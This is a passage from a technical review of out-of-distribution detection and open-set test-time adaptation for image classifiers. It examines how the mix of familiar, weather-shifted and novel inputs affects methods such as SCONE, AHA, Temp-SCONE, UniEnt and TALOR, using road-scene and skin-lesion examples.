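Here w_u is the chance that x and x′ come from the same original image, and w_l measures how readily two labelled images of the same class produce them. η_u and η_l set the balance between these two kinds of link. A blurred sunny car may look like a blurred snowy car, so a chain of links can connect sunny cars to snowy ones.

The leading eigenvectors of the normalised matrix of link strengths give each point a short list of features, which are similar for strongly linked points. The full matrix is far too large for real data, so Wang and Li train a network on a loss that has the same solution. This loss pulls linked copies together and pushes random pairs apart. They then fine-tune the network on the labelled images and detect novel images by their distance to the nearest ID images.

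They analyse a small example that translates easily to the road. It has five types of image: sunny cars, sunny trucks, snowy cars, snowy trucks and deer. Let α be the chance that an alteration makes an image look like the same class in the other weather, and β the chance that it makes it look like the other class in the same weather. Both are small, and changing class and weather at once is rarer still. With η_u = 5 and η_l = 1, the first three eigenvectors separate cars from trucks if

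β < (9/8) α

The features, up to scale, are then (1, 0, −1) for cars and (1, 0, 1) for trucks in either weather, and (0, 1, 0) for deer. A classifier trained on sunny vehicles also classifies every snowy one correctly. If β is larger, the third eigenvector separates sunny from snowy images instead. Cars and trucks in the same weather then have identical features.

The factor 9/8 is specific to this example, in which all five types are equally common. Let s be the total weight of one sunny class in the graph, counting labelled and wild images, and b the weight of the same class in snow. To the same level of approximation, the condition becomes

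β < α (s + b)² / (4sb)

In the example, s is twice b, so the factor is 9/8. The factor is 1 when s and b are equal and about 3 when s is ten times b. The mixing weights therefore help determine whether snowy cars are grouped with sunny ones, although the method does not take the weights as an input. In theory, the condition is easier to meet when snow is rare, but a network trained on a finite sample with few snowy cars may not learn the link.

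The example also assumes that an altered deer almost never looks like a vehicle. But an altered motorcyclist could easily look like an altered cyclist, so the graph would link them much as it links cars in different weather.

The next table compares the graph method with SCONE on the CIFAR-10 mixture with π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, in percent.

| Novel images | Accuracy on shifted, SCONE | Accuracy on shifted, graph | FPR95, SCONE | FPR95, graph |
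|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.69 | 86.62 | 10.86 | 0.13 |
| Cropped LSUN | 84.58 | 85.88 | 10.23 | 1.76 |
| Textures | 85.56 | 81.40 | 37.15 | 12.05 |

The graph method is much better at detection on all three collections, but its accuracy on shifted images is about four points lower on textures, and its ID accuracy is one to two points lower throughout. The average improvement of 8.34 points over five collections is smaller than these three rows suggest, so SCONE must have been slightly ahead overall on the other two, places and resized LSUN.

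### What a small label budget buys

A few human labels can supply information that unlabelled data lacks. The human-feedback method of Bai and colleagues uses SAL's gradient score to select k wild images, and a person assigns each one a known class or marks it as none of them. The images with a known class are added to the classifier's training data, and the rest serve as the detector's novel examples.

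The results below are percentages for the default mixture, with textures as the novel data. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the labelled images are the highest-scoring ones.

| Labels | Accuracy on shifted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SCONE) | 85.56 | 37.15 |
| 100 | 86.62 | 22.16 |
| 500 | 89.96 | 7.50 |
| 1,000 | 90.31 | 4.91 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 89.22 | 9.45 |
| 2,000 | 91.09 | 3.60 |

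With 1,000 labels, accuracy on shifted images was on average 5.82 points higher than SCONE's, and FPR95 was 15.16 points lower. Most of the gain doesn't depend on clever selection, since labeling randomly chosen images achieved 86% of the reduction in FPR95 on textures. Selecting by free energy did slightly worse than random selection, with an FPR95 of 10.89%.

When people can label only a few images, the choice of images matters. When they labelled the 100 images nearest to the 95% ID threshold, only 6 were novel, and FPR95 was 41.72%, worse than SCONE without any labels. The top 100 contained 43 novel images.

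Bai and colleagues also prove a bound on the classifier's error on shifted images and argue that it supports their selection rule. But the bound grows with the difference between the gradients of ID images and those of the selected shifted images, and picking the images with the highest scores tends to increase that difference. As printed, the bound also includes twice the largest possible loss, so it would hold for any classifier.

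### AHA, a search for the most ambiguous images

Labelling the highest-scoring images works less well when novel images are common. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak) used free energy to rank a mixture of 30% familiar, 40% shifted and 30% novel images. Of the top 500, 413 were novel images (textures) and 87 were shifted ones (noisy photographs). The detector learned little more from so many textures, and the classifier got few new examples of known classes.

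Their method, Adaptive Human-Assisted OOD learning, looks for the score at which known and novel classes are equally common among the wild images. Nearly all images far below that score show vehicles, and nearly all those far above it show deer, so a label there rarely corrects a mistake. Near the threshold, about half of the labels contradict whatever the detector decides. Under smoothness assumptions, this score λ is also the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the wild sample, because it maximises

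(number of known-class images below λ) − (number of novel images below λ)

The threshold depends on the mixing weights. If deer became three times rarer, three in four images at the old threshold would show vehicles, and the threshold would move towards higher scores. AHA doesn't need to estimate the weights separately, because it uses the labels to find where the two groups are equally common.

The search is like finding a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle and then moving left or right. A single label is unreliable because both vehicles and deer occur near the threshold, so the algorithm keeps a range of plausible thresholds and narrows it as labels come in. It then uses the rest of the labeling budget on equal numbers of images on either side of the resulting threshold. The search counts ID and shifted images together because class labels don't distinguish them.

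The table gives the results for 500 labels, with accuracy and FPR95 in percent. "True threshold" means the researchers used the hidden labels to find the threshold exactly.

| Images labelled | ID | Shifted | Novel | Accuracy on shifted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 87 | 413 | 85.44 | 8.47 |
| Near the 95% ID threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 87.55 | 9.50 |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 88.80 | 4.69 |
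| Around the true threshold | 14 | 237 | 249 | 88.93 | 4.81 |

AHA has to search for the threshold but does about as well as a method that already knows it. On SCONE's default mixture, Bai and colleagues report that a few hundred labels raised average accuracy on shifted images from 84.95% to 90.00% and cut average FPR95 from 19.33% to 3.54%. These results are close to those of the human-feedback method with 1,000 labels.

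The mixing weights probably explain much of why choosing the highest-scoring images worked well in the earlier experiments and poorly here. With 10% novel data, even the top 100 images included slightly more from known classes than from novel ones, so the most ambiguous images were at the top of the ranking. With 30%, novel images dominated the top, and the ambiguous images ranked lower. Free energy and the gradient score also rank images differently, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the mixing weights.

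### Estimating the weights from labels

Engineers may also want to use the labels to estimate π_s, but the estimate is biased if an algorithm chose which inputs to label. In the human-feedback experiment, π_s was 10%, but the novel share was 43% among the inputs with the highest scores and 6% among those near the ID threshold. In the AHA experiment, the novel share was 53% among the labelled images and 30% in the wild sample. AHA looks for groups of images in which about half are novel, so its labels would give a share near 50% for many different mixtures.

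This bias does not directly harm the detector, because its loss averages ID and novel examples separately. It matters when someone uses the labelled share in place of π_s, for example to plan staffing for alarms.

A random sample avoids the bias because every wild image has the same chance of selection, so the expected novel share is π_s. The standard error for k labels is √(π_s(1 − π_s)/k). With π_s = 0.1, it is 3 percentage points for 100 labels and just under 1 point for 1,000. However, random labels produce a somewhat weaker detector than selected ones (9.45% versus 4.91%), and class labels leave π_c unknown even when the sample is random.

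Engineers can meet both aims if every image has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose they divide 10,000 wild images into the 1,000 with the highest scores and the other 9,000, then label 50 random images from each group. If 20 of the first 50 and 1 of the second 50 are novel, the estimated number of novel images is 0.40 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 9,000 = 580, so π_s is about 5.8%. The unweighted share, 21 in 100, would be far too high. Labelling only the highest-scoring images rules out this correction, because the others then have no chance of selection. The corrected estimate is still uncertain, because the one novel image in the second group accounts for 180 of the 580. If the engineers had found two there, the estimate would have been 7.6%.

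## When the weights change or the categories blur

An estimate of the mixing weights describes the period in which the engineers collected their sample. The weights change with the seasons. They also change when the engineers revise what counts as a new class rather than a changed style, even if the images stay the same.

### A threshold tuned for the wrong season

Suppose autumn traffic is 70% ID, 10% covariate-shifted and 20% novel, and winter traffic is 40% ID, 55% shifted and 5% novel. The engineers have one detector with two possible thresholds. The strict threshold rejects 5% of ID images, 40% of shifted ones and 90% of novel ones. The lenient threshold rejects 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows the number of mistakes per 1,000 images.

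| Season | Threshold | Known vehicles rejected | Novel images accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Strict | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| Autumn | Lenient | 17 | 100 | 117 |
| Winter | Strict | 240 | 5 | 245 |
| Winter | Lenient | 59 | 25 | 84 |

Engineers who tuned the system on autumn data would pick the strict threshold, which in winter makes almost three times as many mistakes as the lenient one. They would not see the problem in FPR95, which is 10% in both seasons. The alarm rate would hardly help either. With the strict threshold, it rises only from 25.5% of all images in autumn to 28.5% in winter, because the system rejects snowy cars in place of the missing deer.

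SCONE's energy margin can go wrong in the same way, because engineers choose it from the share of one particular wild sample that the detector marks OUT.

### Temp-SCONE penalises changes in confidence

Temp-SCONE keeps SCONE's training objective and adds a penalty when the network's confidence changes between time steps. Naiknaware and colleagues measure confidence in two ways. One is the average confidence. The other is average thresholded confidence (ATC), the share of inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold. The penalty is

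w × ( max(0, previous ID value − current ID value) + max(0, current shifted value − previous shifted value) )

where w depends on the size of the change. If average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.85 on ID images and rises from 0.60 to 0.70 on snowy cars, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The second term is odd, because a network that is learning to recognise snowy cars should become more confident about them. With ATC as the paper defines it, a higher value means less confidence, so the same formula penalises the opposite changes, unless the code counts the inputs above the threshold instead.

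In the algorithm, the penalty tracks the network's confidence using separate averages for ID and shifted images, so a rise in π_c leaves it unchanged. The paper's formal objective pools the two groups instead. If confidence is 0.9 on ID images and 0.6 on snowy ones, the pooled average falls from 0.87 to 0.75 when the snowy share of the pool rises from 10% to 50%. A change in the weather would then count as instability in the network during training.

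Naiknaware and colleagues neither estimate the weights nor report the values they used. Their training procedure loads the ID, shifted and novel images as separate sets at every step, with new labels for the ID images. Engineers who have only unsorted wild images could not compute the penalty this way.

Two of the data sets follow real changes over time. CLEAR contains photographs from ten periods, and Yearbook contains portraits of American high school students from seven periods spanning a century. Naiknaware and colleagues made the shifted images by adding noise or blur and took the novel ones from other collections. On both data sets, they report higher accuracy on noisy images than SCONE achieved. With a vision transformer on CLEAR, accuracy on clean images also improved, and the ATC version had the lowest FPR95 in the later periods. With a convolutional network, clean accuracy was slightly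 lower at first and the detection results were mixed.

Temp-SCONE brought no consistent gain on a sequence of four unrelated data sets (CIFAR-10, Imagenette, CINIC-10 and STL-10). With a convolutional network, noisy images as the shifted data and house numbers as the novel data, its FPR95 at the last step was about 89%, compared with 80% for SCONE. Some of these differences are probably random, because FPR95 differed by up to 15 points between versions even at the first step, when there is nothing to compare with and the penalty is zero. Accuracy fell from about 93% on CIFAR-10 to 5% on Imagenette. Imagenette has a different list of ten classes, so that step changes the task itself, and stable confidence could not have helped much.

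### Adapting to a stream that contains new classes

Another response to changing data is to keep training the network after deployment. *Test-time adaptation* updates a network on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, usually a batch at a time. A widely used method called Tent lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how evenly each prediction spreads probability over the classes. This tends to strengthen an already correct prediction for a snowy car, but for a deer it raises the network's confidence in a wrong class, such as truck.

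Open-set test-time adaptation is meant to prevent this by treating known and novel classes differently. In the standard experiments, every image has the same kind of corruption, so a batch contains snowy cars and snowy deer but no sunny scenes. The ID share of the three-part mixture is therefore zero, and π_c and π_s add up to 1. The methods still have to separate known classes from novel ones, which they cannot do from unlabelled data alone.

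UniEnt, which Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, proposed, separates them by fitting a mixture to one score per image:

1. Using the original network, compare the image's features with a prototype of each known class, and take the highest similarity as the score.
2. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. Fit two bell curves to the scores, along with a weight for each curve.
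4. Mark an image as a known class if the chance that it came from the curve with the higher mean is at least 0.5. Mark the others as novel.
5. Update the network to lower the entropy on images marked as known and raise it on those marked as novel.

The fitted weight is in effect an estimate of the novel share, and changing it moves the cut-off. If the curves have means of 0.7 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55 when both kinds are equally common, 0.48 when 10% of the images are novel and 0.62 when 90% are. UniEnt therefore adjusts to changing weights, unlike a fixed threshold.

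This adjustment assumes that the scores of each kind follow a bell curve and that known classes score higher. A batch without deer violates the first assumption. The fit still returns two groups, but the lower one may just be the snowiest cars, and the method then trains the network to be uncertain about them.

UniEnt improved on Tent when half of every batch was novel. With corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the known classes and corrupted house numbers as the novel ones, Tent had an accuracy of 79.38% and an AUROC of 65.39%, both worse than without any adaptation. UniEnt raised them to 84.31% and 92.28%. But when Lee, Lee and Lee (2025) ran UniEnt's filter on CIFAR-100 images mixed with textures, in *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, it marked more than half of the known-class images as novel. They attribute these errors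 to the filter's use of scores from the original network, which has learned nothing about the new conditions.

Their own filter applies a fixed threshold to the adapting network's entropy. Used alone, it reinforces the network's mistakes, because training makes the network more uncertain about images it was already uncertain about. They therefore add a second filter, based on a running average of the network's past parameters, and raise the entropy only when both filters mark the image as novel. With CIFAR-100 and house numbers, accuracy was 26.27% with the first filter alone, 55.83% with the second alone and 58.27% with both. Combining the predictions of the original, adapting and averaged networks raised accuracy to 62.59%.

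UAPA, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026), also uses a fixed threshold. Its score combines similarity to the known classes with the network's uncertainty. Replacing it with UniEnt's fitted mixture, and keeping everything else the same, raised average FPR95 on the two CIFAR benchmarks from 20.58% to 25.90%.

UAPA rescales uncertainty within each batch, from 0 for the least uncertain image to nearly 1 for the most uncertain, so under the same threshold an image can count as known in one batch and novel in another. Suppose a snowy car has a raw uncertainty of 0.35. In a batch with deer, where raw values range from 0.2 to 0.8, its rescaled value is 0.25. In a batch without deer, where they range from 0.2 to 0.4, it is 0.75.

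*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) proposes TALOR, a method that leaves the network unchanged and corrects each image's features before the final layer. Like Temp-SCONE, it starts from a mixture whose novel share varies over time. In every batch of 64 images, TALOR scores each image by how much of its feature vector lies in directions the final layer hardly uses. It fits two bell curves to these scores, one for each group of images. It then estimates a correction for each group and blends the two according to the chance that the image belongs to each.

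TALOR depends much less than UniEnt on getting the split right. A misplaced image gets a slightly wrong correction under TALOR, whereas under UniEnt it pushes the network in the wrong direction. On corrupted ImageNet images, the unadapted network had an average AUROC of 68.0%. A single correction for all images raised this to 82.4%, separate corrections with the fitted split raised it to 83.5%, and separate corrections with the true split would have given 86.3%. TALOR also improved accuracy by 6.1 points in a test without novel classes, where the two groups could not have corresponded to known and novel images.

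All these methods work on images. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*, Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) extend the approach to inputs that combine several types of data. They find that performance closely follows the difference in entropy between known and novel inputs, and they train the network to increase that difference.

### What happens as the novel share varies

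Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with 0.25 to 1.75 novel images per known image, so novel images made up 20% to 64% of the total. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-100 and house numbers. STAMP is an earlier method that trains on a stored set of inputs selected as reliable.

| Method | 20% novel | 33% | 43% | 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 64.97 | 69.34 | 67.61 | 68.15 |
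| STAMP | 54.89 | 47.58 | 90.21 | 90.97 |
| UniEnt | 87.56 | 89.47 | 89.31 | 86.96 |
| Lee and colleagues | 94.67 | 96.74 | 97.39 | 96.50 |

STAMP has an AUROC of 92.61% at an even split but does slightly worse than guessing when a third of the images are novel. A test at a single share would have missed this difference. Raising the share of novel images from 20% to 64% also lowered accuracy, from 41.97% to 21.97% for Tent, from 60.89% to 58.04% for UniEnt and from 64.83% to 61.01% for the method of Lee and colleagues.

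Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of novel shares, from 10% to 90%. They report the open-set classification rate, the share of known-class images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly, averaged over all rates of wrongly accepted novel images. UAPA's rate was stable up to 70% novel and dropped at 90%. UAPA beat the best competing method at every share, by 3.28 points at 70% but by only 0.61 at 90%. TALOR improved on the unadapted network in a combined measure of accuracy and AUROC, by 8.2 points at 20% novel, 9.7 at 50% and 10.2 at 70%. None of these experiments tested a novel share below 10%, although new classes may well be rarer than that on a real road.

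Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, criticise the usual practice of fixing the novel share of every batch at 50%. They varied this share and also let novel images arrive in bursts, with one to three entirely novel batches between batches of known classes. If all batches are the same size, one novel batch per known batch makes the data 50% novel overall, and three make it 75%. The table compares accuracy in percent on corrupted ImageNet images at the same overall novel share. OSTTA and SAR are methods that skip inputs that appear unreliable. SAR here uses batch normalisation, which rescales features using the statistics of the current batch.

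| Method | 50% novel, mixed | 50%, bursts | 75% novel, mixed | 75%, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | 35.5 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
| OSTTA | 38.3 | 37.8 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| SAR | 26.3 | 13.9 | 18.4 | 19.2 |

Li and Shelhamer conclude that the methods are sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to bursts. However, with the same share of novel images, UniEnt and OSTTA each have almost the same accuracy in mixed batches as in bursts, so their accuracy seems to depend on how many novel images arrive rather than how they are grouped. SAR is less predictable.

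In their results, UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47.2% with 25% novel inputs to 53.6% with 75%, which contradicts their statement that every detection measure gets worse as the novel share rises. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The novel images in this test show objects related to the known classes, and adaptation improved accuracy far more than detection.

### Which shifted inputs should pass

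So far, the mixture weights have changed because the data did, but they also depend on where engineers set the boundary between inputs to accept and inputs to reject. Naiknaware and colleagues state the usual expectation that a model should still classify inputs correctly under covariate shift.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* takes a different position on some shifted images. Its classifier learns to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. The paper then treats photographs with ink or charts as inputs to detect, although the lesions still belong to the two known classes. The paper's reason is that these objects can make the classifier less accurate and, unlike a new camera or hospital, don't appear in the records stored with the image.

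The same study shows how much the boundary between covariate shift and a new class depends on the list of labels. Ink on skin counts as covariate shift, but ink on pills and metal nuts from a factory counts as a new class because the classes there are kinds of defect. The study doesn't fix the boundary, on the grounds that defining it in advance would presuppose a perfect detector.

The study's test images illustrate how the choice changes the weights. Suppose we pool its 6,316 clean skin photographs, 8,964 photographs with colour charts and 2,358 with ink, ignoring any overlap. Let π_s be the share of the pool that the system should reject, and π_c the share that is shifted but should be accepted.

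| Rule | ID share | π_c | π_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all known classes | 35.8% | 64.2% | 0% |
| Reject ink only | 35.8% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| Reject ink and colour charts | 35.8% | 0% | 64.2% |

The images are the same in every row. A detector that accepts 90% of the ink photographs does well under the first rule but has a false positive rate of 90% under the second. Human labels have the same problem, because a random labelled sample estimates π_s only under the instructions the labellers received.

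Whether to accept all the shifted images or reject some depends on whether the classifier still works on them. That suggests drawing the line by measured accuracy on each kind of shift, which again requires labels. π_c and π_s would then also depend on the classifier, since a better one could safely accept more of the snow images.

Detectors do not follow any of these rules closely. The study tested 40 detection methods and found that most detect an unfamiliar object more easily if its colour resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. With reddish lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The researchers recoloured the charts in the photographs and so ruled out other differences between the images as the cause. They attribute the effect to colour changes falling along directions in which the training features already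 vary a lot, which the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. The share of ink photographs that such a detector rejects therefore depends partly on the colour of the ink.

### Describing shifts more finely

Engineers could avoid some of this by describing shifts in more detail. Gao and colleagues use four categories, which separate new classes in a familiar style from new classes in a changed one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats each type of corruption and each outside data set as its own family. The right response can differ between families. A noisy image may need cleaning, a corrupted one may be useless, and a new class may be worth learning.

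Jaziri and colleagues found that existing detectors separate CIFAR-10 images from other images well, but give overlapping scores to the different kinds of unfamiliar image. They also prove that a single score can't distinguish all distributions if it gives different images the same value. For example, if a snowy car and a deer both have an energy of −2, moving probability from one to the other changes the data but leaves the distribution of energies the same.

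The argument also applies to a list of several scores, as long as some different images have the same value for every score. Adding scores leaves fewer such images, so the theorem supports using more scores, but it doesn't show how many are enough or that any particular pair of shifts, such as snow and deer, is hard to tell apart.

Jaziri and colleagues' method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise step by step. DISC compares images during denoising and computes many statistics, including one measure of structure and one of perceived similarity. Together, these statistics measure how an image differs from the training data at several levels of detail. The researchers report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors at telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs and can also classify the type of shift.

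In the mixture formula, each family would get its own component and weight. If the road images were 20% drizzle, 10% heavy snow, 5% slush on the windscreen and 5% deer, moving slush from "accept" to "reject" would change π_c from 35% to 30% and π_s from 5% to 10%, without any new estimates. But the engineers would first have to estimate four weights instead of two, and they would still have to decide where to put any kind of shift that nobody had listed.

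### What simulated mixtures leave untested

In the main experiments, researchers chose the weights themselves, which let them measure errors exactly. But a method's ranking can depend on that choice, as STAMP's did.

Simulated components may also be easier to tell apart than real ones. The novel images usually come from a different collection, with its own subjects, cameras and cropping. When Hu and colleagues took the novel classes from the CIFAR collections themselves, UAPA's AUROC was 64.30%, compared with an average of 94.72% when the novel images were house numbers. Much of the success on standard benchmarks may therefore come from recognising which collection an image came from.

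The shifts are similarly clear-cut. In their main tests, the adaptation studies by Gao, Hu, Lee, Li, Yang and their colleagues all corrupt ImageNet or CIFAR images at the highest of five severity levels. Real winter weather also includes drizzle and light snow, which overlap with the familiar data and make the share of familiar inputs ambiguous. The photographs in CLEAR and Yearbook do change over the years, but researchers add the noise and the novel classes.

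A simulation can change the weights without changing the components. On a road, snow might bring different animals closer to the traffic, which would change π_c, π_s and the appearance of the novel images together. The experiments that vary one share at a time do not test this. They also start with a known component for every image, so they cannot show how a method handles images that people would assign to different components, such as the pickup with a snowplough.
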